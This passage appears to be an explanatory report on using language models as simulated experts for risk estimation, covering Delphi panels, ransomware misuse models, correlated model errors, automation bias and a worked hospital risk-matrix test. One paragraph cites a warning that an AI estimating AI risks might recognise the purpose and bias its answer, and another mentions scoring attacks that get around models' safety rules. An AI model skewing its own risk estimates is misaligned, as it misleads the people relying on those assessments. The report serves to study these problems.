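The task was also easier than most risk estimates, because the panel could place the missing agent between similar ones, while a risk register rarely contains twenty similar hazards with known frequencies. In one explanation, the estimate for GPT-4o was about 30%, below two Claude models that had scored 60% and 38% and above a smaller model that had scored 22.5%.

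A model can respond to new evidence too strongly or too weakly. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study in which ice experts had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. They then gave the GPT-5.1 panel newer measurements, in which each ice sheet's contribution was within 0.2 mm of its earlier trend. The panel's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%, and one for the year 2300 went from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. The new measurements clearly affected the estimates, but nobody knows how much the estimates should have fallen, if at all, and Lorenz and Fritz make no claim about the right amount.

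### From a benchmark score to a number of attacks

A success rate on a benchmark differs from an attack frequency because the benchmark has a fixed list of exercises and no defender who reacts, and the researchers decide how many attempts each agent gets. The yearly number of successful attacks also depends on how many criminals try, how often they try and how well their targets defend themselves. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, describe this as a gap between what evaluations measure and what risk models need.

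Researchers have tried to bridge the gap by asking experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of how criminals or states might use AI in cyberattacks. Each one multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

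The researchers first estimated each factor assuming attackers had no AI help, using incident reports and similar data. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task and all easier ones. One such question, from the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, is how likely a criminal group with full access to the AI would be to develop a certain type of malware.

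Nine human experts answered these questions for one of the nine cases, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. (Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays.) Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five personas, made the estimates for all nine cases.

### Where simulated and human experts differed

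In the ransomware case, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did. The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, but the simulated experts' certainty showed no clear pattern.

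The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because both groups started from the same figure for attacks without AI and a probability can't exceed 100%. If the starting figure is 70% and everyone expects AI to help the attacker, two people who choose at random between 70% and 100% will differ by only 10 percentage points on average. The number of attackers has no such limit, so estimates of it can differ more widely.

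Errors also compound when estimates are multiplied together. If a simulated panel's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each half the human experts' estimates, its total is an eighth of theirs. Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

Narrow ranges can even make a risk seem to fall when the best guess rises. For quantities, the risk models use a distribution with the mean

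(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 10 attackers, with a range of 5 to 100. The mean is 24.2. A simulated expert predicts that AI will raise the most likely number to 12, with a range of 8 to 16. The mean is now 12, so the model shows the number of attackers halving. Murray and colleagues believe this effect helps explain two scenarios in which present-day AI appeared to reduce the total risk. The other reason was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

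Models do not always give low estimates of quantities. Lorenz and Fritz asked panels of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 the same ransomware questions. The table shows the median answers for the most capable hypothetical AI. The last column multiplies the two medians to give a rough estimate of the total.

| Source | Attackers | Attempts per attacker | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
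| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 panel | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Opus 4.1 panel | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The two models were about equally accurate on the benchmarks, but their totals here differ by a factor of 19. The gap isn't apparent from their explanations, because both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, about equally often. The panels differed in their estimates of how much growth those limits would allow.

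Human panels disagree too. In an earlier study of malware development, two groups of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated this study, and GPT-5.1's estimates were only 5.0 points from one group's, so they must have been further from the other's.

### When the panel talks itself out of the intended answer

One question in the ransomware study shows how the Delphi rounds can go wrong. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. The literal answer is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, but the human experts read the question as the average among victims who pay, as the study intended, and started from $550,000.

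In both model panels, four of the five personas started from about $165,000. This was a reasonable reading of a badly worded question, but a risk model that applied the 30% payment rate again would produce $49,500. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the intended quantity clearly, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

In the original version, the one Opus persona that read the question as intended first answered $575,000. After seeing the others' much lower answers, it cut its own to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly identified the cause of the disagreement. None of the Opus panel's written explanations included the $165,000 starting point. It appeared only in the longer reasoning that the model produced before answering, which users often don't see.

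The personas added little variety. For the ransomware questions, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round and by 0.5 after seeing the summary. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 afterwards. Estimates from personas on one model are therefore close together after one round, even where another model would give a quite different answer.

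### The case for and against simulated experts

The main argument for simulated experts in the workshop report is that human ones are scarce. Few people understand both AI and, say, attacks on power grids, and their time is expensive. Some workshop participants doubted that models could replace them, but there was strong interest in finding out. Jackson and colleagues also cite studies in which models' estimates were internally consistent or correlated closely with those of human experts. (Three of the report's authors also worked on the AI-misuse models.)

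One objection to models' estimates is that they reflect the training data, so they may be less accurate for subjects that people have written little about. Different models can also disagree, and because human experts disagree too, there is no firm standard to compare the models with. Policymakers may also distrust a model's estimate even if it is as accurate as an expert's.

Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when a language model estimates the risks of language models, since a capable system might recognise what the estimate is for and give a biased answer. This matters for the AI-misuse models but much less for a hospital estimating the risk of burst pipes.

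Experts are scarce, which is a good reason to test simulated ones, but it doesn't make the simulated experts' estimates more accurate. If a register has no expert estimate for a hazard, a model can fill the gap in seconds, and the register will then look complete. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining model estimates with human oversight and continuing to validate those estimates.

They also argue that agreement between several risk models built on different assumptions increases confidence. That is true if the differences between the models are real. Much of the case for asking several language models depends on the same condition.

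### 241 models, one answer

The closest agreement so far comes from a survey about human extinction, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He took the question word for word from a survey that 1,321 AI researchers had answered.

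| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
| AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% | 23.0 points |

Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which makes the models' spread look smaller. Judging from the reported consistency between runs, single answers would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is still only a quarter of the researchers' standard deviation.

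This agreement is weak evidence that the risk is 10%. The models learned from much of the same text, which may include the survey and its published results, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also train models to answer sensitive questions in acceptable ways, which could push them all towards a moderate number. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

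The answer can't be converted into a score for a yearly likelihood column because the question has no deadline. A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, but over 100 years it is about 0.1%.

Kauk gives reasons not to dismiss the answers entirely. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same best guess but a higher upper limit. These patterns would be surprising if every model were just repeating one published number. Kauk suggests that the answers could partly reflect the models' knowledge of their own abilities, since other studies have found that models have some such knowledge.

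The evidence for this is thin, as Kauk acknowledges. Price is a rough measure of ability, and more capable models might also retain more of what people have written about the risk. Newer models' estimates were no higher, although they were closer to one another. As a better test, Kauk proposes training a model without the published estimates to see whether its answer changes. This resembles hiding the agents' names, but it is much more expensive because the information to be removed is in the training data instead of the prompt.

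### What five similar opinions are worth

Averaging helps less when the estimates share errors. Suppose k estimates have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average is then as precise as the average of

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For five estimates with a correlation of 0.8, n is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 1.19. So five opinions are worth about 1.2 independent ones. However many more are added, n can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

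| Correlation between errors | Worth of 5 estimates | Worth of 241 estimates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 241 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

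Shared errors also make a panel look more precise than it is. Suppose each estimate has a typical error of 10 percentage points and the correlation is 0.8. The average of five still has a typical error of 9.2 points. But the five estimates will be close together, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Someone who assumes they are independent will divide this by the square root of 5 and report an error of 2 points. (The formula doesn't cover a fixed bias, which averaging leaves unchanged.)

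The correlation between models' errors is unknown for quantities that nobody can observe, so researchers measure it on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

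The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is coded 0 or 1. Two forecasters who give heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin have identical errors by this measure, although neither has made a mistake.

Tasks with an answer key avoid this problem and give lower correlations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine models provided as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the more than 99.9% expected if their errors had been independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten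 models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles didn't remove the shared errors.

A correlation of 0.8 is a pessimistic assumption for models from different developers. It may be more realistic for five personas on one model, particularly after a round of feedback has brought their scores within half a point of one another.

### Finding a second opinion that adds something

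A less accurate model can add more to a combined forecast than a better one if it makes different mistakes. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts from a pool of five models. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate by itself, but leaving it out lowered the combined score the most because its forecasts differed from those of the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were so similar that removing either one had almost no effect. The test had only 113 questions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

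In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) found the same pattern with 15 models. A program that learned to weight their forecasts tended to give more weight to models with unusual errors than to accurate ones. On questions that no model could have seen in training, the plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The learned weights lowered it to 0.241.

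Learning such weights requires past questions with known outcomes. An organisation that wants to estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack has none, so it can't find out which models make independent errors on that question. It could use weights from other forecasts, but a model whose errors are independent of the other models' errors on elections may share their errors on ransomware.

Varying the evidence may help more than varying the personas. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes research in which giving each model a different part of the evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions. It also reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of the same model. The hospital could give one model the incident log and another the supplier's failure data, and collect both estimates before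 either model sees the other's.

Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round estimates and the differences between models, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow. For the ransomware case, the recorded range would run from about 8,000 attempts a year (GPT-5.1) to 158,000 (Opus 4.1). Averaging the two totals would give about 83,000, roughly ten times the lower estimate and half the higher one.

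## How model scores become data and how people read them

Suppose an analyst types that average, 83,000 attempted attacks a year, into a spreadsheet. Four steps can make the number look like an assessment.

1. Two language models state their numbers, about 8,000 and 158,000, and give reasons.
2. The analyst enters only the average in a table.
3. Someone copies the table into a report and leaves out the note saying that language models supplied the figure.
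4. A manager reads 83,000 as the result of an assessment and sets a budget with it.

This process makes a guess look like data, even if nobody lies. Most of the information about uncertainty is lost at step 2, because the cell doesn't show that the models differed by a factor of 19. Step 3 makes the loss hard to repair, because a reader who doesn't know where the figure came from can't look up the spread. If the analyst had asked one model once, there would have been no spread to report, because a single answer doesn't show how different the next one might be.

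*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns researchers against treating model outputs as fixed data and explains that errors can spoil an analysis even when they are small on average. Suppose two wards are equally risky, but a model scores hazards 0.3 of a level too high for the ward that writes long incident reports and 0.3 too low for the ward that writes short ones. The average error is zero, but the two wards' scores will differ by 0.6 of a level.

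Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right on economics than another's. Even with the best models they tested, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, mostly because the labels missed a real difference. The models are now old, and none of the tasks involved scoring hazards. The researchers also reviewed 93 papers on labelling text with models, and 48 of the 85 that recommended the practice disregarded validation.

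### Fifty-six attacks on four scales

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether common security scales suit attacks on language models, such as prompts that get around a model's safety rules. They collected 56 attacks and used GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI to score them, arguing that scoring them all by hand could have taken months or years. For each item on each scale, they averaged the three models' values and rounded the result. They also reviewed the models' reasoning.

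They tested this procedure on nine known software flaws that already had human ratings on two of the four scales, CVSS and SSVC. SSVC sorts flaws by how urgently someone should act. The following results are counted from their published comparison.

| Scale | Items that matched the human rating | Flaws with every item matching |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 66 of 68 | 7 of 9 |
| SSVC | 27 of 36 | 1 of 9 |

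The CVSS result is impressive, but the flaws date from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have seen the published ratings in training. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) lists the same kind of overlap between training and test data as a weakness of its own tests. The models could not have recalled scores for the 56 attacks, because none had been published.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. That could explain the two SSVC mismatches about active exploitation. Three other mismatches concerned how much control an attacker gains, which is less likely to change over time. The researchers didn't compare the models with human raters on the other two scales, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating.

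Their main finding was that the scores varied little between attacks, and they concluded that the scales are inadequate for such attacks. On DREAD, for example, nearly all the damage scores were 7, 8 or 9 out of 10. But the raters could also have caused the low variation. If three models give one attack 5, 7 and 9 and another 9, 7 and 5, both attacks average 7. Models may also use too little of a scale. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a model rated teaching videos from 1 to 5 in a single call, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, compared with 1.22 for the reference scores.

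Some of the uniformity in the scores is probably real. The models recorded a working demonstration for 53 of the 56 attacks, which isn't surprising because the attacks came largely from research papers. To find out how much of the remaining uniformity comes from the models, security specialists could score a dozen of the attacks on the same scales. If their scores varied much more than the models' scores, the scales would not be the main cause of the uniformity.

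The researchers state in their abstract that three language models supplied the scores, and they list each model's values in an appendix. This disclosure lets readers find mistakes. For example, an attack called DeCop has DREAD scores of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 5, which average 7.0, but the paper lists its overall score as 6.4 and its rating as "medium". Another attack with the same five scores gets 7.0 and "high". Someone who copied only the overall scores would copy the mistake without being able to notice it.

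### Household hazards and two models that agreed

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether language models can plan household tasks for robots safely, for example without putting metal in a microwave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 separately rated the severity of the benchmark's 41 types of hazard from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the two ratings and divided the results into four levels, from "low" to "severe", with boundaries at 4, 7 and 8.5.

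The two models' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94, so they put the hazards in nearly the same order. This is good evidence of reliability but weak evidence of validity, because different models often make the same mistakes. For example, both could rate every hazard too high. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) found a shared upward shift when five models judged assessments of merchants' payment risk. Their scores averaged 0.46 points above those of 26 payment experts, and comparing the models only with one another would not have revealed this gap.

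Farag and colleagues also asked three judges from their own organisation to rank the two hazards in each of 30 pairs, with the hazards in each pair taken from different levels. The majority of judges agreed with the models' order for 28 pairs (93.3%). GPT-5.2 agreed with that order for 84% of all pairs from different levels.

This supports the order of the levels, though with 30 pairs the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 98%. Half the pairs were two or three levels apart, where the order should be easy to judge. The check doesn't show that the "severe" hazards are severe enough for that label, and nobody compared the ratings with injury records. The boundaries depend partly on how the scores happened to be distributed, and a small change in one rating can move a hazard to another level. Two ratings of 8 make a hazard "high", but an 8 and a 9 average 8.5, which is enough for "severe".

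These limits matter little for the benchmark's main results, because written rules determine whether an action is hazardous and a simulator counts the violations. The severity levels only break the results down further. Farag and colleagues explain where the levels came from and call the score a "severity proxy". The danger is that another team could take the four levels from the dataset and use them to decide which hazards a robot may ignore.

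*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) describes a stronger check of its dataset, which contains model-made scores for the risk of handing work tasks to AI. In a double-blind test, 31 experts rated a sample of the tasks. The rank correlation with the models' scores was 0.57 for technology experts and 0.53 for experts in law, ethics and management. On ambiguous tasks, the experts' odds of choosing a higher risk level were about 1.9 times the models'. A test that only compared pairs of tasks could have missed that difference.

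### Longer explanations, more trust

Readers who know a score came from a model still have to decide how much to trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied this with 301 people and three models that are now old. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

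Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models got only about half of them right, and people accustomed to better answers would naturally guess too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities.

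In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at spotting mistakes (their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the answer came with only a statement of the model's confidence). A long justification beside a likelihood score could therefore make a manager trust the score more without helping them judge whether it is right.

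Trust also depended on the wording, so matching the wording to the model's internal confidence might help. When the researchers kept only the cases where the two matched, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the answers people then chose for themselves were no more accurate.

Explanations don't always make people more confident in their decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident with either of two types of explanation or none. Their average confidence rose slightly when the AI was more certain, from about 5.6 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Whether the AI's advice was correct made even less difference.

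### Do professionals correct the scores?

Some of the closest evidence on professionals comes from radiologists, because they use a standard scale called BI-RADS to rate how suspicious a breast image is. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented written cases. Each case included a line such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 80%" and an interpretation. About half the figures were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

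In an earlier experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate real mammograms after seeing a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI. The table shows how often readers chose the right next step in the trainee study and the right category in the mammogram study.

| Readers | Correct when the AI figure was right | Correct when it was wrong |
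|---|---|---|
| Early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected the advanced trainees almost completely, but it gave the very experienced radiologists only partial protection. One possible reason is that the radiologists had more cause to trust the AI. Its first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The trainees saw many large errors, and the advanced ones gave the wrong figures a median trust rating of 1 out of 5. A risk register in which most scores look plausible is probably closer to the mammogram study. (The trainee study had no condition without an AI figure, so it can't separate the help from right figures from the harm done by wrong ones.)

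Dong and colleagues tested whether people who have already committed to a score will follow a model. Twelve experts rated teaching videos from 1 to 5, then saw the model's scores and reasons and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had planted 26 errors of at least two points. The experts expressed disagreement with a planted error only 44% of the time, and only 55% of the time when the error was four points, the largest possible on that scale. But they rarely changed their own ratings, so most of the errors had little effect on the final scores. Agreement among the experts rose after they saw the model's scores, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. A later reader could mistake some of that agreement for independent confirmation.

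*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 71 people looked for failures in an AI shopping assistant. When they had AI help, the model's assessment came first. If the model flagged a failure, the person's severity rating matched the model's 81% of the time. People rated 43% of the exchanges "high" or "critical" with AI help and 14% without it. They submitted 150 of 160 model-written reports unchanged. These figures don't prove that people copied the model, because it may often have been right, and the AI also helped them find more serious failures. But a person's name on such a report is weak evidence that someone checked the severity.

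Reviewers' attitudes to AI also affect their accuracy. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that reviewers who liked AI left more of its errors uncorrected. Sceptical reviewers changed more correct answers but were more accurate overall.

Professionals do better in other research. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker overreliance on AI, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Following a model can also be the right choice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes earlier research in which a language model improved doctors' treatment decisions, although doctors with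 the model did no better than the model alone.

### A record that someone can inspect

Defenders of model scores can fairly reply that human scores, too, are often treated as data when nobody can trace the judgment behind them. A risk register may contain a 3 that an engineer chose in a meeting five years ago without recording why, and the engineer may have left.

An organisation using a model can easily save the prompt, the answer and the reasons, and can run the same request twenty times. An engineer asked to judge the same hazard twenty times would remember the previous answers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that builds such a record automatically. Ordinary software lists every combination of controller, action and type of error in a system, and the model must either describe a hazard for each one or explain why none applies. The tool then saves a file linking each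 hazard to the losses it could cause and the safety rules meant to prevent it. A reviewer can see that the model addressed every combination, but not whether its entries are right.

This advantage exists only if the organisation keeps enough of the record for someone else to check the score.

| What to keep | What it lets a reviewer do |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and date | Tell whether a rerun uses the same model |
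| The full prompt, including pasted documents and old scores | Look for missing evidence and anchors |
| Every run and every wording tried | See the spread, and whether someone picked a convenient result |
| The whole answer, before rounding | Recover the range and the caveats |
| The specific evidence for each score | Check the evidence instead of judging the prose |
| The human reviewer's own score from before seeing the model's | Tell a judgment from a signature |
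| Results of tests against incidents or expert ratings | Judge validity, which reruns can't show |

The date matters because companies update their models, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* limits its conclusions to the versions and dates it recorded. If a company withdraws a model, nobody can run it again, so the organisation should do the reruns when it makes the assessment.

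Keeping a record of every prompt wording tried guards against deliberate selection. Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed by choosing among models and a few paraphrases of the prompt. Readers could not detect this selection from a record that contains only the final prompt.

The reasons should point to evidence that a reviewer can look up, such as three pump failures in last year's log. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people switched appropriately between their own answer and the AI's 12% more when explanations cited specific evidence from the question. Longer explanations without such evidence may only increase trust.

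Checking a sample of a model's labels can also help researchers correct estimates based on those labels. For *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube accounts that change owners and are repurposed, researchers had experts label some of the material a model had labelled, then used the differences to adjust their estimates for the whole dataset.

Finally, each score has to appear with its origin, because a complete record in a folder doesn't help a manager who sees only a 3 in an amber cell. The row should include a note such as "model estimate, 20 runs, range 2 to 4, no incident data" and a link to the record. Anyone who copies the score should copy the note with it.

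## A worked test of one filled-in matrix

A hospital can test a model's likelihood scores with a spreadsheet before relying on them. Suppose a model has filled in a matrix of IT hazards, and one row is the patient record system going down for more than an hour at some point in the coming year. A probability of 1% to 10% makes this row amber, and 10% to 50% makes it red. The hospital and its figures are imaginary, but the findings from named studies are real.

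### Step 1: repeat and rephrase

The hospital asks for a probability instead of a level, because a level doesn't show how close the estimate is to the edge of a band. It writes four versions of the prompt and runs each one five times for every hazard. The versions can differ in the order of the instructions or the format of the answer, but they must describe the same event. A version that asked about "an outage of over four hours" would describe a different risk and should get a different score. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, similarly treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a new instrument.

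The hospital then converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Adding 0.69 on this scale doubles the odds, so a change from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 10% to 18%.

The converted answers vary for three reasons. Some hazards get higher scores than others overall (variance 1.0), a new wording changes a hazard's score (0.5), and rerunning the same wording changes it again (0.3). Only the differences between hazards are useful, and reliability is their share of the total:

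reliability = between risks / (between risks + phrasings / number of phrasings + runs / total number of queries)

For one query, this is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.56. For four phrasings with five runs each, it is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5/4 + 0.3/20) = 0.88.

The hospital can estimate all three variances from its 20 answers per hazard. The five answers to one prompt show the run variance. The averages for the four phrasings have a variance of 0.56, of which reruns contribute 0.3/5 = 0.06, so 0.5 comes from the wording. The averages for the hazards have a variance of 1.14, and subtracting 0.14 for wording and reruns leaves 1.0. (This assumes that a new wording affects each hazard independently. A wording that raised every score equally would not change the ranking, but it could still push hazards over the edge of a band.)

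If the hospital reran only one prompt, the effect of its wording would look like a real difference between hazards, and the hospital would calculate (1.0 + 0.5) / 1.8 = 0.83 instead of 0.56. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports a figure of this kind. A model made each of 6,075 forecasts three times from the same input, and about 96% of the variance was between survey responses. This shows that the forecasts were repeatable, but not that they would stay the same if the prompt were worded differently.

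The choice of model can matter more than the wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. The choice of model contributed 43.8% of the variance in the average result, while wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. The hospital's figure of 0.88 is the reliability of scores from one model. If 0.4 of the hospital's 1.0 were specific to that model, the reliability across models would be only 0.6 / 1.14 = 0.53.

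Reliability also depends on which hazards are in the register. With errors of the same size, single-query reliability is 0.83 for a register of very different hazards (variance 4.0) and 0.24 for one of similar hazards (variance 0.25). *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same effect for a related statistic. In simulations of a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how varied the answers were. A fixed pass mark such as 0.7 is therefore hard to justify. The hospital should also report the size of the error, which for one query is a standard deviation of √0.8 = 0.89 in log-odds.

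### Step 2: pass the spread through the matrix

Suppose the model's answers for the outage are centred on 8%, which is −2.44 in log-odds. The red band starts at 10%, or −2.20, which is only about 0.25 higher. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, many of them will fall in the red band.

| Queries for each hazard | Reliability | Share of results above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 39% |
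| 20 runs of one phrasing | 0.66 | 37% |
| 4 phrasings, 5 runs each | 0.88 | 26% |
| 20 phrasings, 1 run each | 0.96 | 11% |

Even with a reliability of 0.88, the outage would turn red in about a quarter of such assessments. Twenty phrasings would take the same number of queries as the four-phrasing design and more than halve that share, although somebody would have to write the phrasings and check that they all describe the same event.

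Averaging works better for hazards in the middle of a band. If the answers centre on 3%, about 18% of single queries fall outside the 1% to 10% band, but only about 1 in 600 averages from the four-phrasing design do. If the answers centre on exactly 10%, half the results fall on each side however many queries the hospital runs. The hospital should mark such a row as borderline instead of running more queries until the colour stops changing.

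*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) calls a GPT-5.4 forecasting system "highly stable" because its answers to 50 prediction-market questions had an average standard deviation of about 4 percentage points between runs. That variation is small for a forecast of 50%, but it is enough to move a hazard's estimated likelihood from 8% to 12%.

The 8% is only the centre of the model's answers. The true probability could be 1% or 30%, and neither step would reveal it.

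### Step 3: compare with the base rate

To check the scores against outcomes, the hospital collects 100 past cases, each consisting of one hazard in one year. It gives the model only the information that was available before that year began. Ten of the hazards happened, so always answering 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09, and the model scores 0.081. The Brier skill score compares the two:

skill = 1 − model's score / base-rate score = 1 − 0.081 / 0.09 = 0.10

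*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses the same baseline for a classifier with no skill. The hospital's model reduced the error by a tenth.

This result depends on very few events. Suppose the model gave 35% to 20 cases, of which 6 happened, and 7.5% to the other 80, of which 4 happened. If two of those six events had happened among the other 80 cases instead, the model would have scored 0.092, which is worse than forecasting the base rate for every case.

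The improvement of 0.009 has a standard error of about 0.010, so its 95% interval runs from −0.011 to 0.029. In terms of skill, the model could be anywhere from about 13% worse than the base rate to 33% better. If the pattern of results stayed the same, it would take about 520 cases for the interval to exclude zero. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, likewise found that it takes a few hundred forecasts to establish skill at predicting infrequent events.

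Checking calibration takes even more data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated medical model on 100 patients, about 43 of whom had the event. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the tests. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 events and 100 non-events, though Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size for each evaluation. At a base rate of 10%, collecting 100 events takes about 1,000 cases, or 25 years of records from a register with 40 hazards. At a base rate of 1%, it takes 250 years, so hospitals would have to pool their records.

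The hospital must also score the model and the baseline on the same cases, because chance affects the Brier score. If each of 100 independent hazards has a 10% probability, the number of events will usually be between 5 and 16. A forecast of 10% for every hazard scores 0.05 in a year with 5 events and 0.138 in a year with 16, although the forecast is equally good in both years.

The Brier score also penalizes understated risks only lightly here. In these 100 cases, always answering 0% scores 0.10, which is better than the 0.1125 for always answering 25%. *The problem with the Brier score* uses the same probabilities to argue against the measure. The hospital should look separately at any event the model gave a probability near zero.

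### Step 4: change the evidence

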